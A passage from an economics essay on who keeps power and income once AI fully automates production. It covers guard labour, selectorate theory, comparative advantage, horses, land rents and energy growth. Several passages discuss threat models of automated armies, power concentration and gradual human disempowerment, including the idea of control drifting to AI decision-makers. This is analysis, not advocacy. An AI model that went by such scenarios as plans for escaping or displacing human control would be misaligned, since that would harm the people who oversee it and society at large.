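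The result depends heavily on the two shares. As a percentage of today's wages, spending on people would be:

| Owners consume | 1% of it on people | 10% of it on people | 30% of it on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of output | 0.2% | 1.7% | 5% |
| 20% of output | 3% | 33% | 100% |
| 50% of output | 8% | 83% | 250% |

The first column may be realistic if owners pay people only for live performance and similar services. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up about 1.1% of US GDP, according to Forethought. The last column covers the case where owners also want human teachers, nurses, cooks and drivers. The top row would fit owners who would rather accumulate capital than spend it. Patel notes that Mark Zuckerberg pays for martial arts instructors and dancers but keeps most of his wealth in Meta shares, where it can compound.

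If the shares stayed constant, spending on people would grow as fast as output. It would equal all of today's wages after another eight or nine years in the middle case, and eventually in the low cases. The long-run outcome therefore depends less on the size of the shares than on whether they shrink. If the share that goes to people halved every time output doubled, spending on them would never increase. Trammell's points about time and new goods are reasons to expect the share to shrink.

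The number of owners also matters. At today's world output of roughly 100 trillion dollars a year, the middle case gives 20 trillion a year for human services. If there are 10,000 owners, each spends 2 billion, enough to employ 40,000 attendants at 50,000 dollars each. An owner who spent one minute with every attendant would need about six weeks of waking hours. She might still want people she never meets to weave her carpets or tend her forests by hand, but a wish for human company could not account for most of the spending. With ten million owners, each would employ a more plausible 40 people, but the owners would no longer be a small group.

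The total also doesn't determine how many people would have jobs. Twenty trillion dollars could pay 400 million people 50,000 dollars each, or two million people 10 million each. Buyers who want the best singer or the most famous surgeon make the second outcome more likely. Where one attendant is as good as another, competition for jobs could spread the money more widely but lower pay, as it did for the chauffeur in the cap. Some of the spending would never reach workers. In US arts and recreation, wages account for only a little over half of output.

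The buying power of that pay is just as uncertain. Imagine a household that now spends half its income on manufactured goods and half on rent and energy, and whose pay falls by two-thirds. If goods become 90% cheaper, it can buy as many as before with 5% of its old income, leaving about 28% for rent and energy. At today's prices, that would buy a little over half of the space and power it used to have. If the owners' demand for land and electricity doubled those prices, the same money would buy little more than a quarter.

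## What owners need in order to stay in power

Land and power stations are little use to an owner who cannot keep other people off them. Property has so far depended on police, courts, soldiers and a public that mostly obeys. Under premise (3), the owners could keep what they have without any of these people.

### The work of guarding

*Guard Labor* (Bowles and Jayadev, 2004) tries to count the people whose job is to uphold an economy's rules rather than to produce anything. Its term *guard labour* covers workplace supervisors, private guards, police, court and prison staff, the armed forces and the people who make military equipment. It also covers prisoners and the unemployed, because the fear of joining them makes other people follow the rules.

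Across 17 rich countries, guard labour ranged from about a tenth of the labour force in Switzerland to more than a fifth in Britain and the United States. These figures leave out police and private guards, because comparable data did not exist. More unequal countries had more guard labour, with a correlation of 0.91, almost entirely because they had more supervisors. Bowles and Jayadev warn that this correlation does not show that inequality causes guarding. Supervisors are the hardest group to count, because a foreman who watches his crew also solves technical problems. According to the Santa Fe Institute, Bowles and Jayadev wrote in 2014 that the share of US workers in guard labour had risen fivefold since 1890, when the homicide rate was much higher.

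Most of this effort goes into controlling workers. In Spain, Greece, Britain and the United States, supervisors and the unemployed together made up about a fifth of the labour force. An owner without workers has nobody to supervise or threaten with dismissal, so fully automating production would remove most of the need for guard labour, even if the police were still human. Owners would still want protection against theft, revolt and invasion, but this takes fewer people. The military's share of the US labour force fell from 5.4% in 1966 to 1.5% in 2002.

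Machines already do some guarding. In the 1980s, US trucking companies installed trip recorders, which logged each truck's speed and idle time. Drivers with recorders slowed down. Self-employed drivers lost business, because their advantage had partly been that they had their own reasons to save fuel. The companies could read the recorders only after a trip, so the devices were useful only for controlling drivers, not for directing trucks on the road.

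Soldiers are harder to control than lorry drivers, and more dangerous when they refuse orders. In 1917, troops in Petrograd mutinied after being ordered to fire on demonstrators, and the tsar abdicated within days. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that autocrats are limited because they need people to carry out their orders, and people often refuse when the orders are too inhumane. Machines would remove that limit. Premise (3) therefore depends more on how many people could bring the owners down by refusing to cooperate than on how many guards the owners employ.

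### How small a ruling coalition could become

*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, by Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, defines the *selectorate* as the people who have an institutional say in choosing a leader, and the *winning coalition* as the smallest group whose support the leader needs to stay in power. The winning coalition may be about half the voters in a democracy, or a few dozen officers in a military dictatorship. According to selectorate theory, leaders with larger coalitions emphasize effective public policy more, because private rewards have to be divided among more people.

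Suppose a ruler has 100 million dollars to spend on keeping a coalition of supporters happy. A water system would cost all of it and be worth 200 dollars to each resident. If the coalition has 1,000 members, the ruler can give each of them 100,000 dollars in cash instead, and the water system doesn't get built. If it has more than 500,000 members, each one's share of the cash would be less than 200 dollars, so the ruler builds the system.

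Rulers may also provide public goods because healthy, educated people pay more tax. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024) gives the ruler's budget as

R + Nrφ(g) ≥ pg + Wz

The left side is revenue. R is income that does not depend on the public, and the second term is what the ruler collects from the N residents, who produce more when they have more public goods, g. The right side is spending, which is p for each unit of public goods plus z for each of the W coalition members.

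Full automation would raise R, because machines produce income without the public. It would also shrink the second term, because residents without work or property have little to tax. If the water system used to bring in 60 million dollars of extra tax, which the ruler could share among supporters, it was a better choice than cash payments for any coalition larger than 200,000. Without that tax, a ruler with a coalition of 300,000 would switch to cash. Automation may also reduce W, if machines replace the officials and soldiers whose support the ruler used to need.

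The evidence for selectorate theory is less clear-cut than its mathematics. Critics objected to how the early statistical tests handled control variables. The theory's originators accepted the criticism but maintained that the size of the winning coalition still predicts what governments provide.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) notes that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) says that a dictator's supporters can abandon or overthrow him, but that he would no longer depend on them if AI systems that obeyed him did the state's essential work. Amodei's main fear about autonomous weapons is that too few "fingers on the button" would let a handful of people run an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation.

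A coalition of one would still be hard to achieve, because somebody has to design and maintain the machines and decide whose orders they accept. Machines would not desert a ruler as soldiers might, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that insiders or outsiders might take control of an automated army.

The people who could change whom the machines obey would be powerful because they would be few and hard to replace. If a ruler needs 1,000 supporters and can choose them from 100,000 people, the ruler can pay each one little, because a supporter who defects to a challenger has only about a 1 in 100 chance of a place in the next coalition. If only twelve people understand the machines and the ruler needs all twelve, each can demand a fortune. But such a ruler would need nothing from the billions of people outside the coalition.

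Those people might still revolt. In *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith find that a leader's response to the threat of revolution depends partly on where the government gets its revenue. The leader can suppress freedom of assembly and information, so that people find it harder to organise, or buy people off with more public goods. Suppression also makes ordinary work harder, so a government that taxes work loses revenue. The loss is much smaller for a government funded by income from machines, or for a *rentier state*, one funded mainly by income from a resource such as oil.

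### Adam Smith's diamond buckles

Great landlords in Europe once commanded what amounted to private armies, and they gave them up voluntarily, as Adam Smith explains in *An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Nations* (1776). In a country without trade or fine manufactures, a landlord with more grain than he could eat could only use the surplus to feed other people, who had nothing to give him in return and so had to obey him. Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded 500 pounds a year, took 800 of his own people into the rebellion of 1745. In earlier times even kings could do little against such men, and collecting a small debt on a great lord's land could take almost as much effort as putting down a civil war.

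Trade then gave the lords something to buy for themselves. Smith writes that a lord would give up what could have maintained a thousand men for a year, and the authority that came with it, for a pair of diamond buckles. His money still reached working people, perhaps as many as before. But a jeweller had a hundred or a thousand customers and did not depend on any one of them. The lords dismissed their retainers and granted their tenants long leases in exchange for higher rents. They ended up with no more power than a rich tradesman, and the government could finally enforce the law against them.

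The lords in this story fed their armed men and paid for their luxuries out of the same harvest, so they had to choose between the two. An owner of robots could have both, because a versatile robot can cut diamonds one day and guard a gate the next, and robots can build more robots if the owner wants a larger army. Lochiel also needed his men to show up when he called them to fight, which presumably limited how badly he could treat them. An owner with robot guards would not have this limit.

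The lords' loss of power helped the state because the state kept its soldiers. Under full automation, the outcome would depend on who controlled the fighting machines. If each great owner had some, the owners could defy the courts, as the barons did. If the government had them all, the owners would be rich but unable to resist it, like the lords after they lost their power.

Everyone else might lose the independence that trade gave them. Adam Smith's jeweller could offend a lord without losing his livelihood because he had other customers. People who lived on one owner's charity would be as dependent as a lord's retainers were, but they would have less to bargain with, because the owner would have no use for their obedience.

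### Economic leverage and democracy

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue, in Trammell and Patel's summary, that workers gained political power in the industrial era partly because owners needed them. Industrialisation gave economic power to a large mass of workers who could easily organise, and democracy spread as a result. Trammell and Patel also cite Ben Garfinkel for the claim that people who lose this economic power to AI will lose their political power too.

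Amodei agrees, writing that democracy ultimately rests on the idea that the economy needs the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if it no longer does. He worries that this is already starting to happen. He compares John D. Rockefeller, whose fortune was about 2% of US GDP, with Elon Musk, whose fortune of roughly $700 billion is a larger share. Wealth has become more concentrated, and great wealth can buy influence, but the comparison doesn't show that workers have lost their leverage, since US production would still stop without them.

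Military technology has also affected who has power. The Intelligence Curse gives an example from *Anarchy as Architect*, a paper by MacInnes and colleagues. Bronze weapons were effective but bronze was scarce, so a small elite of chariot-riding warriors dominated the battlefield. When ironworking made it possible to arm much of the population, massed infantry replaced the chariots, and power and wealth became more widely spread. Armies of machines could reverse this, since their strength would depend on chips, metal and energy rather than the number of people willing to fight.

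People have often been indispensable without having power. Enslaved people on sugar plantations did nearly all the work that the planters depended on, but they had no say in government. They faced violence if they withheld their work, and their owners tried hard to stop them from organising. This fits the formula in *When The Future Doesn't Need Us*, in which work gives people power only if they can also coordinate.

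It is harder to judge whether people can keep political power once they are no longer needed, because every democracy so far has needed its population. Pensioners have kept the vote and used it well, but workers who expect to retire one day have a reason to support them. The conditions that sustain democracy may differ from those that created it. While voters are still needed, they could vote to put the machines under public control. Judges and officers could keep obeying the law out of habit and conviction even after strikes had stopped being effective.

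Military officers can refuse orders they believe are illegal, but automation would weaken that safeguard if it replaced them with machines that carry out the orders. Amodei points out that democracies normally have safeguards against turning their armed forces on their own people, but that governments might get around these because AI tools need so few people to operate them.

### Power through destruction

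Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive the loss of economic leverage. They write that real power may consist in "being necessary for production or in being sufficient for destruction". People who can no longer stop a factory by going on strike might still be able to do enough damage to make rulers listen. AI may even give more people this ability, which is usually considered one of its dangers.

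They do not want anyone to be able to bring the world to its knees. They propose using political institutions to deliberately give ordinary people a share of the power they used to get as a by-product of work. They compare this to office workers going to the gym because their jobs no longer keep them fit. They do not specify the arrangement, saying only that it should be possible "with some imagination".

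People who can only threaten damage are in a much weaker position than workers who can strike. Useful workers add V₁ − V₀ to what the owners can achieve, so the owners lose something if those workers disappear. People who can only threaten damage add nothing, and the owners would be better off without them. If concessions to such people cost the owners 10 a year and disarming them would cost 40 once, disarming them is cheaper after four years. Employers have a similar incentive to replace strikers with machines, but they gain nothing by getting rid of workers they cannot replace.

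In a comment under Trammell and Patel's essay, a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that if people could really use violence as leverage, a large and free population would become a liability, and a self-interested state would try to shrink or confine it. The commenter adds that biological weapons mainly endanger other ordinary people, not states, and that they threaten a state less the more it runs on machines.

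If one person could do great harm alone, the power to destroy would also give the most influence to the most reckless people. A strike, by contrast, needs the agreement of thousands of workers, so it usually reflects a widespread grievance. If a million people could each do such harm, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing it in any given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year would be about 63%. A form of power that worked only when thousands of people used it together would avoid this problem, but surveillance could stop them from organizing.

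Threats of destruction do work between some governments. A small nuclear power can make a much larger one cautious. But nuclear governments are few, everyone knows who they are, and they can negotiate for the people they govern. Even between governments, Amodei is not sure nuclear deterrence would hold against a country with far superior AI.

Trammell and Patel make a more promising suggestion when they discuss taxes. They want to redistribute capital itself, not just the income from it, partly because owning capital gives people real power. People who owned a large part of the machines could withhold them, much as workers withhold labour today. But the argument supposes that a small group controls the machines, which wide ownership would prevent. Ordinary people would have to secure that ownership while they still had some other source of power.

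### Rivals within the elite

The owners may not act together. Milanovic expects that some of his "techno-lords" might lead the discontented to displace the others. His precedents are the fall of the Roman republic and the struggles between oligarchic clans in post-Communist Russia.

Roman commanders recruited poor citizens because they needed soldiers. An owner with robot soldiers would have less need for popular support. He might still want people's votes, if elections still decided anything, or their help if he and his rivals were evenly matched. Suppose two owners have 100 fighting machines each, the larger force always wins, and the discontented add as much strength as one machine. Whoever recruits them wins, so both owners would offer them a lot, as large parties do for a small coalition partner in a hung parliament. If one owner has 100 machines and the other has 50, neither has a reason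 to recruit the discontented, because their support wouldn't change the result. Even in an even match, they would be wise to collect their reward before the fighting, because the winner would no longer need them afterward.

The Intelligence Curse cites an argument by MacInnes and colleagues that states cannot organise themselves however they like, because only those that can compete with other states survive. In the industrial era, this competition favoured countries with educated, productive and fairly free populations. Under full automation, it could favour countries that spend as little as possible on their people.

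The AK economy shows how large this effect might be. Supporting everyone else out of the owners' investment cut its growth from 14% a year to 8%. If two countries started at the same size and grew at these rates, the faster-growing one would be about 1.7 times as large after ten years. However, the government could have taken the same amount from the owners' consumption without slowing growth. Competition between states puts a country that consumes more at a disadvantage, but supporting ordinary people slows growth no more than spending the same amount on yachts for the owners.

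Rivalry might therefore give a state a reason to demand more from its elite as well as its public, but it would not necessarily protect the public from the state. Amodei notes that even if no power could defeat the others, each could repress its own population, as the three blocs do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

### Whether the state would need the owners

Owners who do no work may be unnecessary. In *No-One Escapes the Permanent Underclass*, Borretti imagines an automated society as a pyramid. Machines do all the work at the bottom, the state enforces property rights at the top, and between them is a thin layer of shareholders who contribute nothing to either. Aristocrats once served as army officers, but machines could both plan and fight wars.

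Borretti thinks a war would make the shareholders' position clear. In this scenario, the government wants their factories, and they object and go to court. The government then arrests them and transfers the shares to itself, while the AI systems that run the factories keep working as before.

Bowles and Jayadev describe a milder version of this in Bangladesh. The government granted fishing rights in inland waters to cooperatives of fishermen, but few fishermen had the power to keep other people out. They commonly sold the rights to moneylenders and fish merchants, who could enforce them because they had better political connections and networks of clients to watch the water.

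Borretti argues that seizing property makes a state poorer only while people create the wealth. People will not work hard or invest if they expect the state to take the proceeds, but an obedient AI system would work just as hard for a government that had seized it. This is a good argument if the systems obey the government. Borretti assumes they would, because states don't allow companies to own nuclear weapons or fighter jets and would not allow them autonomous weapons either. Amodei likewise says that the main things AI companies lack are a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. But a government that depended on a few companies to build and maintain its AI systems might find it hard to act against them.

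Borretti accepts that his argument depends on how much political power the rich have, and he thinks they have little. In the terms of selectorate theory, shareholders are safe as long as they belong to the ruler's winning coalition. Some may be officials or relatives of officials. Even if shareholders were unnecessary, the state would still need a motive to expropriate them, such as a war. Likewise, being unnecessary is not enough to get everyone else displaced in step (5).

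He then applies the same reasoning to the state. Human leaders are slow and have to sleep, so he argues that governments that left more decisions to AI would defeat those that left fewer, until the remaining officials were figureheads. But speed matters much less in deciding what a country should fight for than in repelling an attack. If he is right, no group of people would control the machines, which contradicts the assumption the whole argument starts from.

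The earlier part of his reasoning doesn't depend on that last step, and it implies that premise (3) may be true of some owners and false of others. People who command the fighting machines might be able to hold on to power with very little help, but people who only own shares need the commanders to respect their property. Shareholders therefore have a selfish reason to want independent courts and a public strong enough to restrain the government. But Borretti doubts that people who already hated billionaires, and then lost their jobs to the billionaires' machines, would rise up to defend them.

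## Whether everyone else could carry on with an economy of their own

If the owners, the army and the government could all do without ordinary people, those people could still trade with one another. A baker would still want her roof mended, and a roofer would still want bread. They already trade with little help from billionaires, and it isn't obvious why they should stop once the owners have robots. Owners who wanted nothing from them would also have no reason to interfere. Step (5) might then fail because people whom the owners neglect can look after themselves.

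Unlike the reply about customers, this one works even if the owners don't need everyone else. Everyone else only has to be able to manage without the owners. Restrepo uses the same idea to argue that AGI would not lower total wages. Suppose 1% of the workforce moved to a "no-AGI zone" and worked exactly as people did before AGI. If a hundredth of the inputs makes a hundredth of the output, the zone would produce 1% of pre-AGI output. The rest of the economy would lose whatever those workers had been adding to it, which under competition equals their pay. Competition also means that no rearrangement can raise total output, so this loss must be at least as large as the zone's output. The workers must therefore have been earning at least their pre-AGI wages before they moved.

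The zone would keep wages up even if nobody moved there, because the option of moving is enough. But people who moved would bring only their skills, and they would also need farmland, fuel and copper. Restrepo's proof does not cover the case where they must compete with the machine economy for these.

### What comparative advantage promises

Everyone else might do better still by trading with the owners. Economists often make this point with Ricardo's principle of comparative advantage, under which two parties can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. *Learning more from horse employment history*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a hypothetical horse that can plough 1 acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, and a tractor that can plough 5 acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both jobs. But each acre ploughed means 5 fewer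 ton-miles of hauling if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

Suppose the farmer has three acres to plough each day and can sell any hauling he has time for. If the tractor does all the ploughing, it has two-fifths of the day left and hauls 20 ton-miles. If the horse ploughs one of the acres, the tractor hauls 30. The horse's work (V₁ − V₀) is worth the extra 10 ton-miles a day, or 2 dollars if hauling pays 20 cents a ton-mile. If the horse costs 3 dollars a day to keep, the farmer loses a dollar a day by keeping it, even if it has a comparative advantage in ploughing.

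Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, a January 2025 essay by Matthew Barnett, applies the same reasoning to people. Comparative advantage shows that both sides gain from trade, but the wage can still be too low to buy enough food. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that the principle does not guarantee a job for everyone who wants one.

The example overstates the horse's value by assuming that the farm can have only one tractor. The horse saves a fifth of a tractor's day, so a farmer who could get another tractor would never pay more for the horse than a fifth of that tractor's daily cost. If a tractor costs 10 dollars a day, the horse is worth at most 2 dollars a day. If the tractor's cost falls to 5 dollars, the horse is worth at most 1. A reader's reply to *What about the horses* makes a related objection, that reasoning from comparative advantage usually takes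 the number of workers as fixed. That assumption fails if machines can build more machines.

Restrepo explains why people could not escape this by specialising. In the textbook case, one country makes cloth, the other makes wine, and each needs the other. But when one partner is enormous and still growing, it cannot leave any essential product to the small one, because the supply would stop growing and limit the growth of everything else. So the large partner makes both goods, and its own costs set their prices.

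A low wage from the owners does not harm people who can refuse it. A family with a field can stay at home and farm if the field produces more than the wage would buy. The wage matters to people who have nothing else to live on. Horses were in that position, which is mostly why they fared so badly when machines replaced them.

### What happened to the horses

The economist Wassily Leontief used the horse in 1966 to show what technology might do to workers. Horses had stayed in demand through earlier changes in transport. A horse could pull about 50 times as much in a canal boat as in a cart, and some observers expected canals to put many horses out of work, but cheaper transport led people to ship more goods. Railways ruined the long-distance coach trade. The number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But passengers and parcels still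 had to get to and from the stations, and the number of horses in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

The internal combustion engine could eventually do all of this work, but in 1940 most US farms still had horses or mules and no tractor. By 1960, the US horse population was 85% below its peak. Most of the jobs that horses kept, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse.

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, gives three reasons to expect people to fare better than horses did. Engines were better than horses by about the same margin at everything, whereas AI may be vastly better than people at some tasks and only slightly better at others. People can also use new technology to become more productive, which horses could not. Finally, people own the machines and will spend part of the proceeds on things that people make.

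His first reason is true, but it helps less than he suggests. Suppose a machine can do the work of 1,000 software engineers but only two economists. An economist is then worth half a machine. If the machine costs 200 dollars a day to run, she can earn up to 100, and if the cost falls to 20, she can earn up to 10. Uneven abilities determine which job a person should take, but the pay still falls with the cost of the machine. His second reason holds only while tools work better with a person using them, and under full automation they don't. His third reason assumes that ownership is widespread, while the argument about the owners assumes that it is concentrated.

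For Tabarrok, unlike most writers on the subject, the worst case is a world of fairly expensive robots with about human intelligence, which take many jobs without making society much richer. He thinks this is possible but unlikely.

Albrecht argues in *You are not a horse* that demand for labour would collapse, as it did for horses, only if human work disappeared from every link in the supply chain of every product anybody buys. A cup of coffee contains the work of the barista, the roaster, the trucker and the farmer, and people who save money on one thing spend it on another that may contain more labour. This is a good argument that demand won't fall to zero, but the farmer in the example sold his horse while it was still worth 2 dollars a day.

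The analogy also doesn't readily explain why horses did not become cheap enough to keep, since tractors made their feed cheaper and the price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. In the comments under the LessWrong essay, its author suggests that stabling, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not become cheaper in the same way. AI might reduce the cost of living more broadly than tractors reduced the cost of keeping a horse, and the author agrees that this weakens the analogy. A reader suggests adding the cost of land, the only item on the list that machines cannot manufacture.

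Horses had no economy of their own to go back to, because they do not work for or trade with one another. They can live without working for people, however, as long as they have somewhere to graze. Wild horses still roam public land in the western United States, where federal law protects them.

### A plot that machines use better

The separate economy also needs land. Suppose a plot yields 1 unit of value a year when a person farms it and 5 when machines use it to produce food or solar electricity, after paying for the machines. If many machine owners want plots, they will bid the rent up towards 5. A tenant who can grow only 1 cannot pay that and has to leave. A farmer who owns the plot can go on growing 1, or rent it to the machine owners for up to 5 and live much better than before.

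In this example, the tenant loses his living and the landlord gets rich from the same machines on the same plot. They shared 1 between them before the machines came, and afterwards the landlord alone receives as much as 5. Restrepo argues more generally in a footnote that even if scarce land pulls wages down, the total of wages and income from land and other scarce resources would rise. He infers that AGI cannot make "us" collectively worse off, since we own those resources just as we own our labour. But land is owned less equally than labour, since many people have no land at all.

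The owners need to outbid a tenant only slightly to displace him. If he pays 0.4 in rent and needs the other 0.6 to live on, he can't match any offer above 0.4. If the owners belonged to something like Carvalho's club and agreed not to bid against one another, they could take the plot for 0.5, and the landlord would gain only 0.1. Sismondi's landlord gave up his vinedresser for a similar gain.

Owning the plot protects the farmer better, but not completely. If the local council taxes land at a quarter of its rental value, the tax on this plot could rise to 1.25, which is more than he can grow. He could let the plot to the owners and pay the tax from the rent, so he would not starve, but he would have to stop farming. His title also protects him only as far as the courts and police enforce it.

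The separate economy could shrink without anybody breaking a law. Imagine a village where 60 families own a plot each and 40 rent land or work for them. If 50 of the landowning families accept offers to rent their plots to the AI's owners, each of them gains, but the 40 landless families are left competing for work on ten plots. The 50 families might hire some of their old neighbours, but they could also buy machine-made goods and services instead. To keep an economy of its own, the village would need some rule against renting land to outsiders, which would cost the landowning families that rent.

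Many people are in the tenant's position. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, according to Trammell and Patel. Real estate, typically their own home, makes up around half the wealth of the poorer half of the population. A suburban house gives its owner somewhere to live but not enough land to feed a family. Ownership can be just as unequal between countries. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's estimate that foreigners own about half of South Africa's natural resources.

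### Wages below subsistence

The plot shows what happens to one piece of land. Barnett's essay for Epoch AI deals with the economy as a whole, using the formula

Y = A × L^a × K^b × T^c

where Y is output, A the level of technology, L labour, K capital and T land. The exponents add up to 1, and each is also the share of income that goes to that input. Barnett treats machines that can do any job as additional labour. If labour grows and nothing else does, each worker adds less to output and the wage falls. If capital and labour grow together, the wage still falls, because land can't grow with them.

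Suppose that labour's share of income is 0.6, capital's is 0.35 and land's is 0.05, and that a worker initially earns 50,000 dollars a year and an acre rents for 100 dollars.

| | Yearly wage | Rent of an acre | Acres a year's wage can rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $50,000 | $100 | 500 |
| Labour grows 1,000-fold | $3,200 | $6,300 | 0.5 |
| Labour and capital both grow 1,000-fold | $35,400 | $70,800 | 0.5 |
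| The same, and technology doubles | $70,800 | $141,600 | 0.5 |

The second row is Barnett's short-run worry, that software workers might multiply much faster than the railways and factories they work with. The third row is his long-run worry, and there the wage falls by less than a third. In the last row, the wage is higher than it was at the start. But a year's work rents half an acre in every case, because technology and capital raise rents exactly as much as they raise wages. That is about as much cropland as the world has per person today, and renting it would take the worker's whole wage.

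So a wage that buys plenty of machine-made goods might not cover food. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, makes this point in reply to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued that even a minute share of an astronomically large output would be a fortune. If most of the growth were in virtual goods while food still depended on scarce land, Pueyo argues, a minute share would buy a minute amount of food. He mentions the part biofuels played in recent famines, when motorists and hungry people were in effect bidding for the same crops.

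The formula exaggerates the danger by treating all land as the same, so that data centres and wheat fields compete for every acre. Machines can work in deserts, and Trammell and Patel mention international waters and outer space as places where capital might go. Better technology might also let people grow food on much less land, although greenhouses and tanks need energy, and solar power takes up land too.

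Barnett expects technology to keep wages up at first, but he is pessimistic about what happens once it stops improving, as he thinks it must. If productivity grew by just 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This is a convincing reason to expect growth to stop within 30,000 years, but it gives very little reason to expect that within the next hundred. He nevertheless puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within a century, though these figures are his guesses and are not derived from the formula.

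In an economy without such machines, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers starve or have fewer children until labour becomes scarce again. Machines would remove this limit, because their owners could use them to replace the lost workers. Barnett argues that the lowest possible wage would then depend on how much energy a machine needs to do the same work, which he expects to be no more than a person needs and perhaps far less. Pueyo is less sure, because human bodies consist of common elements that nature recycles, while today's machines use minerals that are becoming harder to find. People might therefore remain the cheaper option for work that takes little strength or thought. Automation would then be incomplete, and in Pueyo's scenario these workers would earn only enough to stay alive and keep working.

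People whose wages fall below subsistence can still survive if they have other income. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Life after work*, expect wages to collapse while living standards rise, because people also have income from investments and other sources. Like the landlord, these people would not have to live on wages. This is little help to a person who owns nothing and receives nothing from the state.

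### Ten thousand owners, or an economy that doubles every five years

How hard the owners would bid for land and energy depends on what they want them for. Suppose there are 10,000 owners and each uses a megawatt of power day and night, roughly a hundred times what the average American uses, counting industry, heating and transport. Together they would use 10 gigawatts, or 0.05% of the world's total of about 20,000 gigawatts. If each wanted a hundred times more, they would use 5%.

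On these figures, owners with limited wants would have little reason to force anybody off the land. The claim that the owners would need only energy and materials is therefore closer to a reassurance than to the warning that people who make it usually intend.

Growth changes this. Suppose the machine economy starts by using 1% of the energy the world uses today, and its energy use grows by 14% a year, the rate in the AK economy.

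| Years | Share of today's energy use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 10 | 4% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 51% |
| 35 | 98% |

For the first twenty years, the owners' machines would look like one more large industry. Their energy use would grow nearly as much in the last five years as in the first thirty. Anyone who waited for a serious shortage would have only a few years left to act.

Output can grow faster than energy use, because machines become more efficient. If the energy needed per unit of output fell by 4% a year, the machine economy would take about 51 years, instead of 35, to use as much energy as the world does today. The owners could also build new power stations rather than buy existing supply. If solar farms average 10 watts per square metre, generating as much energy as the world now uses would take about 2 million square kilometres, a little over 1% of the world's land. But after another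 33 years of 14% annual growth in energy use, the solar farms would need all the world's land, including farmland and cities.

Pueyo expects other limits too. Even fusion power would eventually warm the planet through waste heat, and fast growth could soon use up any slack a superintelligent economy gained from better technology.

Owners might keep growing because they fear their rivals, whatever they want for themselves. Pueyo goes further and argues that their wants might not matter at all. He assumes that firms grow mainly by reinvesting what they keep, which for all firms together is

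RE = F − wL − (i + δ)K − g

RE is retained earnings, F is output, wL is the wage bill, K is capital, i is the payment to investors on that capital, δ is its loss through wear, and g is net tax. A firm that pays less to workers, investors and the state keeps more and grows faster. Over time, firms that pay nobody come to dominate, much as in natural selection, even if nobody intended it. In the extreme case, i falls to zero and shareholders get nothing either. Pueyo takes some comfort from this because it gives the rich their own reason to oppose such an economy.

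This is a thought experiment in which politics hardly restrains markets and technology has almost no limits, so it shows where one pressure leads when nothing opposes it. A firm cannot starve its shareholders if they can still replace its managers. If a small group controls the machines, it could also tell them to stop. The danger to everyone else is greater if the group cannot agree to stop, or if it only appears to be in control.

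### Land and power today

So far there is little sign that natural resources are becoming the main limit on production. If they were, one would expect their owners' share of world income to rise. That share is about 5%, far below its level in the distant past, and Trammell and Patel see few signs of a recovery. The 5% excludes urban land, which is valuable mainly because other people are nearby and would be less useful to machines. Land far from cities is still cheap enough that the price of the median American house buys over 400 acres of Montana pasture.

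The 5% figure is good evidence that owners could find room for many more machines without displacing anyone. It is weaker evidence that people without land would be safe. In the table of wages and rents, land's share of income stayed at 5% throughout, yet the rent of an acre rose more than 700-fold. A rise in the price of land or energy relative to wages would be the warning sign.

Where owners put machines depends on which inputs are scarce. Trammell and Patel note that American firms are building data centres in the United Arab Emirates and other Gulf states because of the oil there, not the local workforce. They expect that robot factories could be built almost anywhere once they no longer need skilled workers nearby. An owner with that much choice could avoid places where other people already live.

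Data centres that connect to an ordinary grid share it with their neighbours, but they don't necessarily make electricity more expensive. Suppose a region's households use 1,000 megawatts. Generating the power costs 40 dollars a megawatt-hour and maintaining the network adds 20, so households pay 60. Then a data centre arrives and uses another 1,000 megawatts. If the network has spare capacity and new plants can generate at the old cost, the data centre pays half of the network's upkeep and the price falls to 50. If the extra power has to come from old plants that cost 90 dollars a megawatt-hour to run, and the most expensive plant in use sets the market price, everyone pays 90 for generation and 10 for the network, or 100 in total.

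The owners of the cheap plants gain in the second case, just as the landlord did. The two cases differ in how quickly somebody can build new supply, which may take years when it involves transmission lines and permits. Machines that built power stations quickly would bring the region closer to the first case, at least until they ran short of sites. The household is protected today because it can pay 100 if it has to, which it could not do if it were living on a collapsing wage.

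### Losing the roads and the supply chains

An economy of eight billion people could, in principle, make nearly everything that people make now. It would start with today's knowledge and habits of trade, but it might lack today's factories, power lines and ports, many of which would belong to the owners.

*Gradual Disempowerment* calls the worst outcome "absolute disempowerment", in which people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich. The paper describes two economic routes to it. AI systems might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, or the economy might shift so far towards serving machines that it no longer maintains the infrastructure and supply chains people need to survive. Entertainment and conversation might then be almost free while most people could not afford food and housing.

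In the second route, the owners take nothing but stop contributing to shared fixed costs. Suppose a railway costs 100 million dollars a year to maintain and the owners' firms pay 60 million of it. If those firms switch to a line of their own that goes somewhere more useful to them, the other users have to pay 100 million instead of 40 million, so their charges rise to two and a half times what they were. Some of them stop using the railway, and charges for the rest rise again. Fertiliser plants, vaccine factories and chip plants have high fixed costs too. Eight billion customers with an income of their own could easily cover those costs, but a few million people on poor land could not.

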